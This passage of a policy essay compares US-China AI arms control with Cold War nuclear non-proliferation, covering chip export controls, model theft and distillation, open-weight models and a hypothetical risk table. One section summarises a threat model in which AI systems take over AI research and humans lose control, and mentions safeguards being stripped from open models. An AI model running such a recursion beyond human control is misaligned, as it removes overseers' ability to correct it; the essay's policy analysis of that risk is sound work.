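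But the United States withholds its best chips mainly from China. Bessent says the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. He adds that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips, and that he thinks it is "probably many years behind" in doing so. As an official defending the policy, he has reason to say China is behind.

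On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Sellers now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule restricts third countries in order to hold back China.

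Both superpowers had their own uranium and enrichment plants, so agreeing on nuclear export rules did not make either dependent on the other. Under a joint chip rule today, China would have to help enforce a shortage that also hurts China. If China later exports advanced chips of its own, its cooperation will become much more valuable, because buyers could play the two suppliers against each other, as reactor buyers did in the 1950s.

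Chips are also harder to control after delivery than fuel is. The Soviet Union could take back used fuel and the plutonium in it. A supplier could in principle switch off or reclaim its chips, but it could not recover copies of a model the buyer had already trained on them.

### Detecting violations

Inspectors could probably count chips and find large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily spot an American superintelligence project in the desert. It is harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or doing ordinary commercial work.

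A cap on the computing power used in training would give inspectors something to measure, as the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms does for plutonium. Experts dispute that figure, but physics keeps the amount a bomb needs within a fairly narrow range. AI has no known equivalent, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve. A cap that is safe when it is set might soon be too high. The draft treaty with the "not impede" clause bans work that moves materially towards superintelligence because nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

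Theft of an AI model is also harder to detect. If someone steals plutonium, the accounts should show a shortage, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. The thief can use the copy without converting it, so governments might not have even the weeks or months to respond that they would have if someone diverted used reactor fuel.

Companies can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. On 8 September 2026 American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens, the small units of text models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They said this may have happened "with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. If the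 accusation is right, the companies did this for well over a year through what looked like ordinary use.

### How far behind everyone else is

A country that wants a powerful model may not have to build one, because some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough chips can download these open-weight models, run them and remove their safeguards.

In late September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 58 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, 2026). The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro and put its nearest open-weight rivals, both also Chinese, at 45 and 44 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). By these figures, the best open model scored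 about 80 percent as high as the best closed one. In the interview that Brown reports, Bessent similarly called Chinese models "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones.

These percentages do not show how many months behind the open models are, or how dangerous they are. A model can stay the same distance behind the leaders and still become capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that some systems without biological safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed model in January and open models lagged by nine months, controls on chips and closed weights would keep it from most users only until October.

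China's cooperation would therefore matter more for models than for chips, because China is the main source of strong open-weight models, while the United States is the main source of chips. But neither government seems ready to close this route. Bessent thinks that Beijing did not realise how powerful its open models were and has begun to worry about them. In September, however, he called for more open models, to stop the large American companies from dominating the market, while insisting that other countries should not get advanced chips (Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

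### Control over companies and partners

The Soviet state owned its nuclear industry, and American companies needed government permission to export reactors. Competing companies do most of the AI development in both the United States and China. In his Axios interview, Bessent said that American government reviews of new models were voluntary, but that the administration reserved the right to step in if a company went ahead despite safety concerns. He put the responsibility on "the people at the labs".

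Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how, in both countries, the people with the expertise to test and evaluate advanced models are often not the ones with authority. Even a firm promise by Trump and Xi could therefore fail in practice. China's government probably has more direct power over its companies than the U.S. government does, but if it knew about the alleged distillation, it chose not to use that power.

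The American government is also divided. Bessent said he was frustrated by delays at the Commerce Department in restricting some Nvidia chips. Trump put off tougher limits before the Shenzhen summit and told reporters it was unwise to insult China just before arriving. Good relations with Beijing competed with chip controls that week, somewhat as good relations with Pakistan and India had competed with non-proliferation.

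### The danger in the leaders' own work

A nuclear warhead does most of its damage only if someone uses it. Accidents and false alarms made the Cold War arsenals dangerous in peacetime too, but deterrence gave each government a strong reason not to use its weapons. Some risks of advanced AI arise while developers are still building and testing it, and deterrence does little to reduce them.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the most serious of these as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and design their successors without people. They imagine an owner making 10,000 copies of a system that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into one year. They think that if people ran the process at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, losing control would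 be "highly likely and the default".

Only a developer with an advanced model and a great many chips could attempt this. Exempting the United States and China would therefore exempt the two countries where it is most likely to happen first. Their rivalry could also make them less careful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above 10 percent because they thought losing to the other side would be worse.

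The remedy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the threat of sabotage, depends on good intelligence, which the United States lacked when it considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. They also describe a danger in which companies and armies gradually hand over decisions to AI because their competitors do. The threat is poorly suited to that danger because there would be no single project to sabotage.

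Some people building these systems share the concern. On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA. When the Axios interviewer raised similar warnings from AI executives, Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

An exemption makes more sense for terrorism. Each additional developer is another place from which a terrorist group could steal a model, and perhaps another source of models without safeguards. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university centre, notes that neither country benefits if small groups gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. The United States and China could work to prevent this without first agreeing on how fast to develop AI themselves.

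### Would fewer developers be easier to bind later?

A hypothetical example shows how far restricting other developers could reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose two leading developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a system, ten developers further behind each have a 0.1 percent chance per year, and all these chances are independent.

| Situation | Chance that at least one loses control in a year |
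|---|---|
| All twelve continue | 4.9 percent |
| The ten others stop | 4.0 percent |
| All continue, but the leaders halve their own risk | 3.0 percent |
| The ten others catch up and run the leaders' original risk | 21.5 percent |

Stopping all ten followers reduces the danger by less than a fifth, because most of it comes from the leaders. Halving the risk from the leaders reduces the danger more, even if every follower continues.

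The last row supports the main argument for restricting others first. If the followers would otherwise reach the frontier, holding them back now prevents a much larger danger later. It also makes a future agreement easier, since two governments have fewer interests to reconcile and fewer data centres to inspect than twelve. Neither would have to fear that a third country would overtake them both while they slowed down.

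The nuclear record gives this reply some support. Washington and Moscow eventually negotiated deep cuts in their arsenals, which would have been harder if twenty other countries had also had nuclear weapons. But those cuts came only as the rivalry ended, about two decades after the two powers promised to negotiate. If AI research speeds up as Hendrycks and colleagues think it could, the United States and China may not have that long. Meanwhile, their companies would be earning money in a market closed to new competitors and would have more to lose from a limit on their own work.

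The reply also depends on the others staying behind. They can keep closing much of the gap by downloading strong models as long as Chinese companies publish them and Washington encourages American companies to publish more.

The draft treaty with the "not impede" clause would avoid this delay, because its parties would bind themselves at the same time as they pressed other countries. The United States and China would therefore have to accept at the start the kind of firm limit that the United States and the Soviet Union kept out of Article VI. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
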